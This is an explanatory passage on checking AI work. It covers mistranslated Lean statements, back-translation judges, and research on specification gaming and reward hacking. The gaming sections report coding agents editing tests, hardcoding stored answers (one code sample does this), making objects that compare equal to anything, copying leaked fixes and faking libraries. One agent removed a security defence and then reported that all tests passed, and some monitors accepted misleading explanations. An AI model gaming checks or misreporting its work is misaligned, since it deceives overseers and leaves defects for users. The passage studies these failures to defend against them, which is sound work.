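Sometimes a formal statement matches its source, but it is unclear what the source meant. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, some ambiguously. Thomas Bloom collects them on a website and, as Quanta Magazine (2026) reports, had to work out the most sensible version of each. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes an open collection of research problems in Lean, run by Google DeepMind, that includes many of Erdős's. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave the collection's version of problem 124 to Harmonic's AI system, Aristotle. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes an account saying that the system found and formalised a proof within hours.

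The problem starts with a set of number bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. Each base has its own list of numbers whose digits in that base are all 0 or 1. For base 3, the list is 0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on. If the bases *d* satisfy Σ 1/(*d* − 1) ≥ 1, is every sufficiently large number a sum of one number from each list? With bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, 6 = 1 + 5 + 0, where 5 is on the list for base 4 because it is written 11 in that base.

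Aristotle had solved the easier of two questions that Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* lists separately. Erdős and three colleagues asked the harder one in 1996. It also requires every number in the sum to end in a given number of zeros in its own base, which rules out 1 and 5.

People disagree about who made the mistake. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the case a misformalization that nobody detected until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Bloom, in Nguyễn's thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), calls it a correct proof of a question that Erdős did ask, in two obscure collections from 1997. He speculates that Erdős may have meant the harder question and miswrote it. The Lean version did contain one error, an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof did not use it. Bloom's account therefore fits the evidence better. The important difference was between two questions in Erdős's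 own writings, and a perfect translation of the 1997 wording would have had the same result.

In a later case, whether a claim was true depended on how one word was defined. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, reviewed nine formal statements, drawn from seven Erdős problems, that an AI agent had resolved. They judged only four of the problems unambiguously resolved. One of the others concerned the "density" of a set, a measure of how large a share of the whole numbers it contains. The agent proved the claim under one definition of density and disproved it under another, and the claim remains open under a third.

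Such ambiguities are less common than plain mistranslations. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* sorted 291 faults they had fixed, and in at least 83 percent the source was accurate and explicit. By October 2026, Browning and colleagues had counted 511 such fixes.

### Translating back into words

One remedy is to have one model translate the formal statement back into English and a second compare the result with the original. For the faulty dose theorem, the translation might be "subtract a third of 48 and half of 48 from 48", which makes the error easier to see.

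Ospanov and colleagues compared this method with the judgement of Lean experts. They used two translation models, Herald and Kimina, with up to 128 attempts at each problem.

| Translator and test problems | Model judge's approval rate | Experts' approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Herald, original miniF2F | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina, original miniF2F | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| Kimina, corrected miniF2F with full competition wording | 98.4% | 75.4% |

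The judge's approval rate hardly changed, although the quality of the translations varied widely. The judge often dismissed small differences that changed the meaning. Part of the gap may arise because the experts looked only at the first translation that compiled, rather than all 128.

Repeated attempts also make a judge more likely to approve a bad translation. If a judge wrongly approves 5 percent of bad translations and its errors are independent, it will approve at least one of 128 bad translations of the same problem with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>128</sup>, or about 99.9 percent. With only one attempt per problem, however, the judge in this study was too strict, approving 58.6 percent of Kimina's translations while experts approved 88.1 percent.

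Back-translation therefore reintroduces a learned evaluator. Even if the proof is beyond doubt, an overseer who relies on this method has only a model's assessment that the formal statement says what was meant.

### Comparing independent translations

If two models translate the same question separately, software can compare the results by fixed rules. The obvious test is to ask Lean whether the two statements are logically equivalent. For theorems this can be worthless, because any two true statements are equivalent. Lean can prove that the right and wrong readings of the dose problem are equivalent in this sense:

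```lean
example : (48 - 48 / 3 - (48 - 48 / 3) / 2 = 16) ↔
    (48 - 48 / 3 - 48 / 2 = 8) := by decide
```

Comparing the calculations over many inputs is more informative. With a stock of 60 doses, the correct program returns 20 and the faulty one returns 10.

Feng and colleagues built a stricter checker that tests whether Lean reduces two pieces of code to the same form. For definitions and theorems, it can also use an automatic prover. Because a passage can be translated in many valid ways, they fixed the names and overall structure in advance. Even so, the best of 17 models matched the reference translation on only 20.3 percent of tasks.

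A reference helps only if it is correct, and many of CLEVER's references arguably were not. Comparing two fresh translations avoids relying on a single reference, but models trained on similar text may misread a sentence in the same way. Disagreement between the translations therefore shows a problem more reliably than agreement shows that they are correct, particularly when the original wording is ambiguous.

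### Trying to break the statement

Another approach is to look for a proof that the statement is false. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, on both the statements and their negations. When they inspect the results by hand, they mostly find faulty translations. A surprisingly short proof is also a reason to recheck the statement, as problem 124 showed.

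Small tests can expose faults before anyone tries to prove the main theorem. A useful test for the sorting specification is whether it allows only `[34, 70]` as a result for `[70, 34]`. Without the rearrangement condition, it also allows an empty list, so the test fails. Tests and supporting results of this kind make up 36.4 percent of the statements in *Formal Conjectures*.

Models do not always look for such faults when they should. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a project to formalise statistical learning theory, reports three incorrect goals that survived several rounds of the AI agent's own review. Each time, the agent kept failing to prove the goal and proposed increasingly drastic changes to the proof. A person found the real problem by constructing counterexamples. The paper advises rechecking the statement after repeated failures.

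This remedy depends much less on a model's judgement than back-translation does. A model can support the claim that a statement is false with a counterexample or a proof of the negation, which Lean can check. There is no comparable checkable evidence that a formal statement and an English sentence mean the same thing. However, the remedy cannot catch a statement that is true and substantial but not what anyone meant. For example, the theorem that gives 8 doses has no counterexample, because it is true.

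### Checking code, documentation and specification together

Clover, which Chuyue Sun, Ying Sheng, Oded Padon and Clark Barrett introduced in 2023, checks a program's Dafny code, its formal specification and its English description against one another. The Dafny verifier first checks that the code meets the specification. A language model then rebuilds each part from another, for instance by writing a new specification from the description alone, and Clover compares the new version with the original. It compares code with tests and specifications with Dafny, but it needs a language model to compare descriptions.

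This method could catch the program that returns an empty list. A model given the description "sort the patients' ages" would probably write a specification that includes the rearrangement condition, and Dafny could not prove this specification equivalent to one that mentions only order. On a hand-made set of textbook-level programs, Clover accepted up to 87 percent of the correct examples and none of the deliberately faulty ones.

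Clover reduces the role of the learned evaluator without removing it. It also tests only whether the description, specification and code agree with each other. If a model misreads "half of the remainder" and writes all three from that misreading, they will match. Someone still has to compare the description with the original request.

### Expert review with help from models

Models can help experts decide where to look. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems with known labels, asking about six types of error in each. GPT-5.2 found 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of the errors it flagged were real. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87 percent, and 30 percent of those it flagged were real. Both models were better at detecting omissions than changes of meaning in translations that looked complete.

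The newer models that Browning and colleagues used found faults that specialists had missed, and people reviewed every finding before changing anything. After the release, other groups submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements by 2 October, and no further translation errors were found. The proofs are also evidence that those 40 statements are true, since nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system.

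In this arrangement, a false alarm takes up some of an expert's time, and a missed fault leaves the statement no worse than before. The danger arises when people assume a statement is correct because the model didn't flag it, and skip their own review.

### Reviewing a statement instead of an argument

Many readers can miss mistakes in a long written proof. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), a mathematics paper written with AI help, describes a proof that had passed several independent AI reviews. When the author had GPT-5.6 Sol translate it into Lean, gaps appeared on the second day, and the model repaired them. Once Lean accepts a proof, a reader can concentrate on the statement.

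But someone still has to read the formal statement to check that it matches the intended problem. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind project in which only 6.5 percent of 200 graded solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct", and presents complete Lean proofs as the way to close that gap. Lean would reject the solutions with faulty arguments, but it would accept a valid solution to a misread problem.

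How hard a formal statement is to review depends on the definitions it relies on. Claims about sequences of whole numbers use only simple operations, so *OEIS Open* (2026) rates their risk of mistranslation as relatively low. By contrast, one short lemma in Feng and colleagues' textbook depends on 79 other pieces of Lean code, and a reader who checks only the lemma itself could miss an error in any of them. Some mathematics is still too difficult to state formally. Browning and colleagues considered 207 journal papers, put 74 in the two hardest categories, and translated none of those 74.

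For famous problems, experts can agree on a formal statement in advance. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, calls for more of these statements, which would stop a claimant from choosing a convenient wording afterwards. When OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the Lean proof used the statement already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection, with only technical adaptations. In the discussion Rute began, Timothy Chow points out that ordinary results are harder, since an average referee would struggle to confirm that a Lean theorem matches a theorem in a new paper, even if the author is honest and helpful.

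An agreed statement also saves work each time someone reuses it. Bloom reviewed the 18 machine-translated conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* once, and the same statements are now used for every model that attempts them. Adamczewski and Bloom contrast this with First Proof, a test of written mathematics that needs new refereeing for every system. Thirty referees graded 39 answers, with two or three assigned to each.

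Software offers fewer savings of this kind, because most programs need their own specification. With a verifier, people don't have to check the proof, but they still have to understand the specification. In Xie and colleagues' Rust benchmark, the specification was typically almost as long as the program.

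## How systems satisfy tests without doing the task

The mistranslations described so far were accidents. A flaw in a specification does more damage when a search procedure or a training run tries many programs against it, because the process keeps the programs that pass, including those that exploit the flaw. This is called specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines gaming as an action that scores highly but that developers or users did not intend. The definition does not require an intention to cheat.

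Honest errors and overfitting can produce programs that look much the same. Suppose the clinic asks for a program that sorts patients' ages and supplies two test lists, `[70, 52, 34]` and `[61, 20]`. The faulty `insert` function that drops repeated ages passes both tests. This is an honest error because its author was trying to sort and would have written the same code whatever the tests were. A search procedure given only the tests might find a program that reverses the list, which also passes both. This is overfitting because the procedure never had the request, and two examples were too few to distinguish sorting from reversing. A model that has read the request but stores the two expected answers instead of sorting is gaming the tests.

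Altering a test helps distinguish error from gaming. If someone changes an expected answer to a wrong one, a program written to do the task fails the test, while a system that games tests gives the wrong answer and passes.

### Why a search selects wrong programs

Suppose a program gives a wrong answer on 1 percent of inputs. It passes 100 independent random tests with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent. A person who writes one such program will probably find the fault. But if a search generates 1,000 such programs, about 366 will pass. If the search also generates one correct program and picks at random among those that pass, it will choose the correct one about once in 367 tries.

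More tests help quickly. If each of *N* wrong programs fails on at least a share *ε* of inputs, the probability that any of them passes *n* random tests is at most

*N*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1,000 programs are each wrong on 1 percent of inputs, 1,146 random tests bring the chance that any of them passes every test below 1 percent. For a million such programs, 1,833 tests are enough. Ruling out a fault that affects one input in 10,000 takes about a hundred times as many tests as ruling out one that affects one in 100.

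This calculation assumes that nobody used the tests to write the programs. A system that can see the tests can do this:

```python
ANSWERS = {
    (70, 52, 34): [34, 52, 70],
    (61, 20): [20, 61],
}

def sort(items: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    return ANSWERS.get(tuple(items), items)
```

The program looks up the input list in a table of stored answers and returns the matching answer, or returns the list unchanged if there is no match. It passes every visible test, and adding more visible tests only makes the table longer.

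### Early lessons from program repair

Software engineers had this problem before language models could write useful code. GenProg, an automated repair system, edited a faulty program at random and favoured the variants that passed more tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) retells a story from a 2013 talk by Westley Weimer, in which GenProg had to produce a sorted list and returned an empty one. The test checked only whether the output was in order, the same gap that let Dafny verify the clinic's empty list.

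GenProg's developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in real software. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found correct patches for only 2 of the 105. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the reported patches gave the right output even on the test inputs. Some of the test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, and ignored its output.

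Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed the tests, 104 amounted to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or leaving a function early. Some of the patches Qi and colleagues studied removed features that users wanted, and some opened security holes. They also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Kali found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. A related system, AE, did no better than Kali. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) counts 3 defects that AE patched correctly and 24 for which its patches passed the tests but were wrong.

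GenProg was overfitting by the distinction above, because only the tests guided its search. When Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again, it produced no patches. One likely reason is that its search could reach very few correct ones. This is still an improvement for an overseer, because a missing patch does less harm than a wrong one that appears to work. Better tests can also improve patch quality when a search can find correct patches. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) reports earlier findings that overfitted patches often break functions that few tests cover, and that tests with wider coverage lead to better patches.

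### When the tests contradict the request

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) examined whether language models follow the task description or the tests when the two conflict. They took 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 real bug reports from SWE-bench, and had a model alter the tests to contradict the descriptions. One version changed a single expected value to a wrong one, and the other added a test that contradicted an existing test by expecting a different answer for the same input. They told agents to follow the description, to stop and report any flawed test, and not to modify the tests. An agent that passed the tests had therefore almost certainly broken its instructions.

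GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one wrong value and 54 percent of those whose tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9 percent of the contest problems whose tests had one wrong value. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used more varied methods. GPT-5 once replaced a piece of text with an object that counts as equal to any text, so two contradictory comparisons both succeeded. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once wrote a function that counted how many times a test had called it and gave a different answer on the second call.

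Those models date from 2025, but the behaviour has continued. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports a rate of 81 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench tasks with tests altered in the same style. In one example, the task required a defence against login session hijacking, but an agent removed that defence to satisfy a corrupted test, then reported that all tests passed.

Gabor and colleagues object that many ImpossibleBench cases consist of correcting a wrong test, which is arguably desirable even when the instructions forbid it. This is a fair defence of an agent that fixes a test and says so, but not of one that passes a test by creating an object that compares equal to everything, which leaves a new defect in the software.

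### Gaming when an honest solution exists

Gabor and colleagues mainly used solvable problems, because most of the tasks people give agents can be done. They gave three coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and left the test files in the same folder, where the agents could edit them. Nine problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected some valid answers or contained mistakes.

| Agent | Stored test answers, 145 clear problems | Heuristic solutions, 145 clear problems | Stored test answers, 9 ambiguous problems |
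|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 20.7% | 3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 2 |

A heuristic solution passes many of the tests without solving the problem in general. For example, a program might solve small cases correctly and return 0 for every large one, because 0 is usually right. It is a matter of judgement whether this is gaming or a poor but sincere attempt, and Gabor and colleagues put such solutions in a separate category. Stored answers were rare on the clear problems and common on the ambiguous ones, though nine problems are too few to estimate the rates precisely.

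To detect gaming, the researchers withheld up to ten tests per problem and also asked language models to judge the submitted code. The model judges caught more gaming than the withheld tests did. On the clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed all the withheld tests, which came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps. Some honest programs failed a withheld test because they were too slow or overlooked a rare case.

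This result is weaker evidence for learned evaluators than it seems. The comparison of judges used only 12 confirmed cases of misbehaviour, in short programs. Apart from spot checks, people reviewed only the solutions that a judge or some other method had flagged, so gaming that every method missed would not appear in the figures.

Larger projects leave more room for a program to pass its tests and still not work. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set agents 30 such projects, from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine features in ways that the written specification already requires. A reference program passes both sets. For a program *c*, the researchers measure the gap

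Δ(*c*) = *s*<sub>val</sub>(*c*) − *s*<sub>test</sub>(*c*)

where *s*<sub>val</sub> is the share of visible tests passed and *s*<sub>test</sub> the share of hidden ones. Agents of every kind passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs.

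One task was to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines, and submitted a program that looked up its input in the table. This program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the lookup program because it scored higher on the visible tests.

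Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, a common name for specification gaming, but they found that deliberate exploits like this one were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately and failed together. One database could join tables and group rows, but it could not group by a column from a joined table. It passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Such a program is closer to unfinished work than to cheating, so the gap is a poor measure of how often agents cheat, though it is a good measure of how far a perfect score on the visible tests can mislead someone who relies on it.

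### What training against checks teaches

Reinforcement learning also searches for outputs that pass a check, and it changes the model as well as the program. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models in eight settings, five of them outside programming. In one setting, the model had to complete several small tasks and save the answers, but the file describing one task was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format of each answer, and invented a summary of an article that did not exist.

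The researchers compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by further training the first, including with reinforcement learning on reasoning. Gaming was 32 to 170 percent higher in the second model of every pair. Averaged over settings, it rose by 301 percent in the coding tasks and by 43 percent in the others, which fits this kind of training's emphasis on mathematics and code. Part of the rise reflects greater ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything.

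A model might learn particular tricks from such training, or it might learn a more general habit of aiming for whatever earns a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this habit, which they call reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to observe because a model that aims for the score behaves just like one that aims to do the task whenever the grader (the process that scores the output) rewards the intended behaviour.

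Their method separates the two by changing what the model believes:

1. They make two copies of a model and train both on invented documents, such as memos and news articles.
2. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that values honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences.
3. Both copies face a coding task in which the model can either keep a promise to its supervisor or break it to finish the task.
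4. The researchers subtract the second copy's rate of breaking the promise from the first copy's.

If the model aims to satisfy its developers, the difference should be negative. A positive difference means the grader's supposed preference had more influence than the leadership's.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the rates were 87 and 9 percent. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which shows that the model became more sensitive to the grader during an ordinary training run. The released o3 had further training, so these figures do not describe the product.

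The researchers also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The original shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86. An overseer who improves a check will therefore get better programs from a reward-seeking model, but will not be able to tell from the improved scores that the model is reward-seeking.

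### An audit of hidden tests

Hidden tests are the obvious defence, and they completely defeated the table of stored compiler outputs. SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 repair tasks from real projects, had used hidden tests from the start. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) audited the benchmark and found several ways to pass the hidden tests without seeing them.

The simplest method was to find the developers' own repair online. One leading model copied it word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those still passed after the auditors blocked access to the site. Without network access, some agents could not download a library they needed, so they made a fake one. The fake library was not part of the submitted patch, but the tests passed because they ran in the agent's own workspace, where it was still present. To show how weak this arrangement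 was, the auditors wrote a script that repaired nothing but received full marks by replacing the Python interpreter with a program that prints "PASSED".

Dan and colleagues now apply each patch to a fresh copy of the project and run the tests there, which caught the forged libraries. They also block the agent from contacting anything except its model. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, removed every leaked answer from a set of hard repair tasks and found that nearly all the models tested still searched for one, though Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did.

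The audit also found tests that could reject work that followed the instructions. In 141 tasks, the main defect was a test that required something the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular file name. An agent that does what the instructions asked and fails such a test can pass only by guessing the requirement or gaming the test. In 34 tasks, the tests were too weak. Altogether, the auditors repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks.

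### Closing the gaps

Hidden tests lose their value if developers score every candidate on them and keep the best, because the calculation with *N* candidates then applies to them as well. Hiding tests also deprives the agent of useful feedback. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing but lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, although agents could still cheat in other ways.

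Two simpler measures had large effects in the same experiments. Telling GPT-5 to stop and explain any flawed test, instead of telling it to pass all the tests, reduced its cheating rate on contradictory contest problems from 92 to 1 percent, and reduced o3's from above 85 to 33 percent. Letting agents give up and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54 to 9 percent, but it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that such measures reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. These measures depend on the model cooperating, so they give less protection against a model that has learned to seek reward by any available means.

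Stronger specifications leave less to exploit. Checking the sorting program against the two-part specification on fresh random lists immediately exposes the table of stored answers. But richer tests do not always lead to better programs. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database task, rose by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely changed for several other tasks. Their explanation is that more tests help an agent that could do the work but had no signal to guide it, and can backfire when the work is too hard.

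### Proving that a task is broken

If contradictory tasks invite gaming, developers can try to find them before an agent starts. SpecGuard, the system that Biyani and Dvijotham built, does this with three agents. One reads the request and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a Lean program. Another translates the tests into Lean. The last connects the two translations, and Lean then checks a proof that no program *f* can satisfy both:

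¬∃*f*. Spec(*f*) ∧ Test(*f*)

For the clinic, suppose the request says to sort from youngest to oldest and a faulty test expects `[70, 34]` to stay as it is. The contradiction is easy to prove:

```lean
example : ¬ ∃ f : List Int → List Int,
    f [70, 34] = [34, 70] ∧ f [70, 34] = [70, 34] :=
  fun ⟨_, h₁, h₂⟩ => absurd (h₁.symm.trans h₂) (by decide)
```

A function returns one result for each input, so it would need `[34, 70]` and `[70, 34]` to be the same list.

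On SWE-bench tasks with altered tests, Biyani and Dvijotham compared SpecGuard with a language-model judge that took the majority of five opinions. SpecGuard and the judge both used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Verdict | SpecGuard | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory task, detected | 57.0% (51.1% with a Lean proof) | 60.2% |
| Contradictory task, passed as sound | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Contradictory task, no verdict | 34.9% | 0% |
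| Sound task, wrongly flagged | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judge found slightly more of the broken tasks than SpecGuard did. But when SpecGuard failed to find a conflict, it usually gave no verdict, while the judge marked the task as sound. This is an advantage for SpecGuard because an overseer can send the uncertain cases to a person, although flagging all of them would hold back about 24 percent of sound tasks. With Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard's detection rate rose to 72.8 percent.

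Each proof is about the translations, so the difficulties of autoformalization apply here too. The researchers examined 60 of the proofs by hand and judged 52 of the formalizations faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. Of 99 wrong verdicts they traced, 69 percent came from the step that connects the two translations, and none came from Lean's proof checking. The system did worse outside the benchmark. Of 22 real conflicts from GitHub, it detected 9, 8 of them with a proof, and gave no verdict on 12.

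A program that does a task is direct evidence that the task can be done, which is why SpecBench includes a reference program for each project. Failing to find a contradiction does not show this. Dan and colleagues went further for instructions that engineers had corrected during the main review. They had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the official repair, solve the task from the new text alone, and they kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Checking that a task is solvable protects honest agents from impossible demands, but it does not remove the incentive to cheat, which existed in the C compiler task even though that task was solvable.

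### When every program needs a proof

A program that is wrong on one input in a million cannot have a valid proof that it is correct on every input, no matter how many candidates (*N*) the search tries. For example, no proof of `sort_correct` exists for a table of stored answers, because the theorem covers lists that are not in the table.

Proof prevents a system from exploiting untested inputs, but the system can still exploit an incomplete specification. If an empty list satisfies the specification, rewarding verified programs encourages the system to return one, since that program is the easiest to write and prove correct. The weak specifications in Tan's training tasks made this possible. Provers can also exploit faults in the checker, as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did.

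### The evidence that gaming leaves behind

Gaming a mechanical check usually leaves something that people can examine and run. The table of compiler outputs is 2,900 lines of code, and one new test program shows that it does not compile anything. Qi and colleagues produced a failing test for every incorrect patch they studied, so anyone can run the tests to confirm that those patches are wrong.

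In another setting that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues designed, a customer-service model has to send each customer a link for rating the conversation, and it can raise its average rating by sending the link less often to angry customers. A missing link in any single conversation could be an oversight, so the researchers could measure the gaming only by comparing how often angry customers and other customers got the link over many conversations. Gaming a learned evaluator of text can be similarly hard to identify, because a flattering or overconfident answer contains no line that fails when run.

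Evidence of cheating in code is useful only if a reviewer recognises it. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models read records of agents' work and look for cheating. The models detected 86 to 89 percent of cases on contest problems, but only 42 to 65 percent on the larger SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, Claude Opus 4.1 was asked to stop using outdated option names in a web framework, but the test had been altered to require that the outdated name take priority. The model wrote code that passed the test and described it as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the explanation. The code would have failed a correct test, but the monitor had only the altered one.

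Repairs to a mechanical check are also easier to confirm. Once the auditors of SWE-Bench Pro moved grading to a clean copy of the project, they could rerun the same patches and see which ones failed. But each repair blocks only the exploit that somebody has noticed. An agent can still put an imitation of a missing library inside the patch, which grading on a clean copy does not prevent. Dan and colleagues search the patches separately for signs of that.

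## How learned evaluators of free text fail on unfamiliar inputs

The clinic can test its sorting program, but no fixed rule can determine whether a letter will reassure a patient who is afraid of the injection. If a model writes thousands of these letters, the clinic will probably rely on a second model to judge them. The fourth premise of the case for programs is that the second model's judgments give an overseer less reliable knowledge than running and checking code does.

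### How developers build the evaluators

An outcome reward model reads a whole answer and gives it one score. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, survey the ways to train one. If every answer in the training data has a label of right or wrong, the model learns to predict the label. Letters have no such label, so people read two of them and choose the better one. The reward model gives the letters scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, which imply that people will prefer letter A with probability

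1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible. People should prefer a letter that scores 2 to one that scores 1 about 73 percent of the time. The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave them unchanged. A high score therefore means that a letter compares well with other letters, which may all be unfit to send.

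A process reward model scores each step, given the question and the steps before it. Its training labels can come from experts who mark each step as right or wrong, or from an automatic method that measures how often solutions continued from that step reach the right answer. Suppose a model has written that the clinic uses 16 doses on Monday and has 32 left. Developers let it finish the solution ten times from there. If nine attempts reach the correct final answer of 16, the step gets a label of 0.9. A step that miscalculates a third of 48 as 18 might get 0.1. This method needs questions with known answers, and it gives high scores to steps that tend to lead to the right answer, whether or not the steps themselves are correct.

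A language model can judge answers without special training, given the question, one or two answers and some instructions, and it often gives reasons for its verdict. Liu and colleagues find that such judges usually outperform models that output only a score, and that models that reason better tend to judge better. But they report that many evaluators, especially score-only models, do badly on subjects, difficulty levels or formats missing from their training data.

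### Why optimisation leads to unfamiliar text

Suppose people compared pairs of appointment letters, each 100 to 300 words long, and usually preferred the longer, warmer one. A reward model trained on these choices can fit most of them by rewarding length and warmth. A language model trained to raise the reward model's score may then write a sympathetic 2,000-word letter that omits the appointment time. Nobody compared letters like that, so its score is extrapolated from much shorter letters.

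Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs an evaluator was trained on and those it later has to judge. It can happen by chance, for instance when a clinic starts writing to patients in another language, but optimisation makes it systematic. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual course of training, in which higher scores at first go with better work, but strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of text that were rare in the evaluator's training data. Superficial features dominate the score on such text.

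Selecting outputs by score adds to the problem. If a model writes a hundred letters and the clinic sends the one with the highest score, the evaluator has probably overrated that letter, because picking the highest score favours errors that raise the score as well as quality.

### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the extent of this failure. Because human ratings were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true ones. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it, trained smaller reward models on most of these, and then optimised answers against the smaller models.

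Their simplest method was best-of-*n* selection, in which a model writes *n* answers and the smaller reward model picks one. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which records how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-*n* selection it equals

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Let *d* be the square root of this number. The true score, measured from the original model's average, closely followed the curve

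true score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *α* sets how fast the true score rises at first, and *β* sets how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at *d* = *α*/*β*. With the illustrative values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, it gives these results:

| Answers to choose from | *d* | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1 |
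| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

An answer selected from 24 million is on average no better than the first answer the model would have written. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising as the number of answers grows, so a developer who watches only that score would think the answers were steadily improving.

The researchers chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000, where *d* is about 3.2. The last row of the table is outside the range they tested. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with ln *d* in place of *d* inside the brackets. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance.

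Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall in true quality. Suppose an evaluator's score is the true quality plus an unrelated random error, both normally distributed with the same spread. On average, half of any gain in the score is then a real gain in quality, so more selection still produces better answers. For true quality to fall, the evaluator's errors must behave differently at extreme scores, as they do when high-scoring text is unlike the training data.

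Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train a model directly on people's preferences, but this did not remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement-learning formula to such methods, using GPT-4 to judge quality, and the formula matched the results well.

### How much optimisation the data can support

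Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that developers allow, the best attainable improvement grows roughly as

√min(ln *M*, *K*)

The limit in *K* arises because a model that stays close to its starting point can improve only by a limited amount. The limit in *M* comes from how much the comparisons reveal. In the researchers' simplified setting, the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so *M* comparisons give information about at most 2*M* answers. No method can do better than picking the best of those, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

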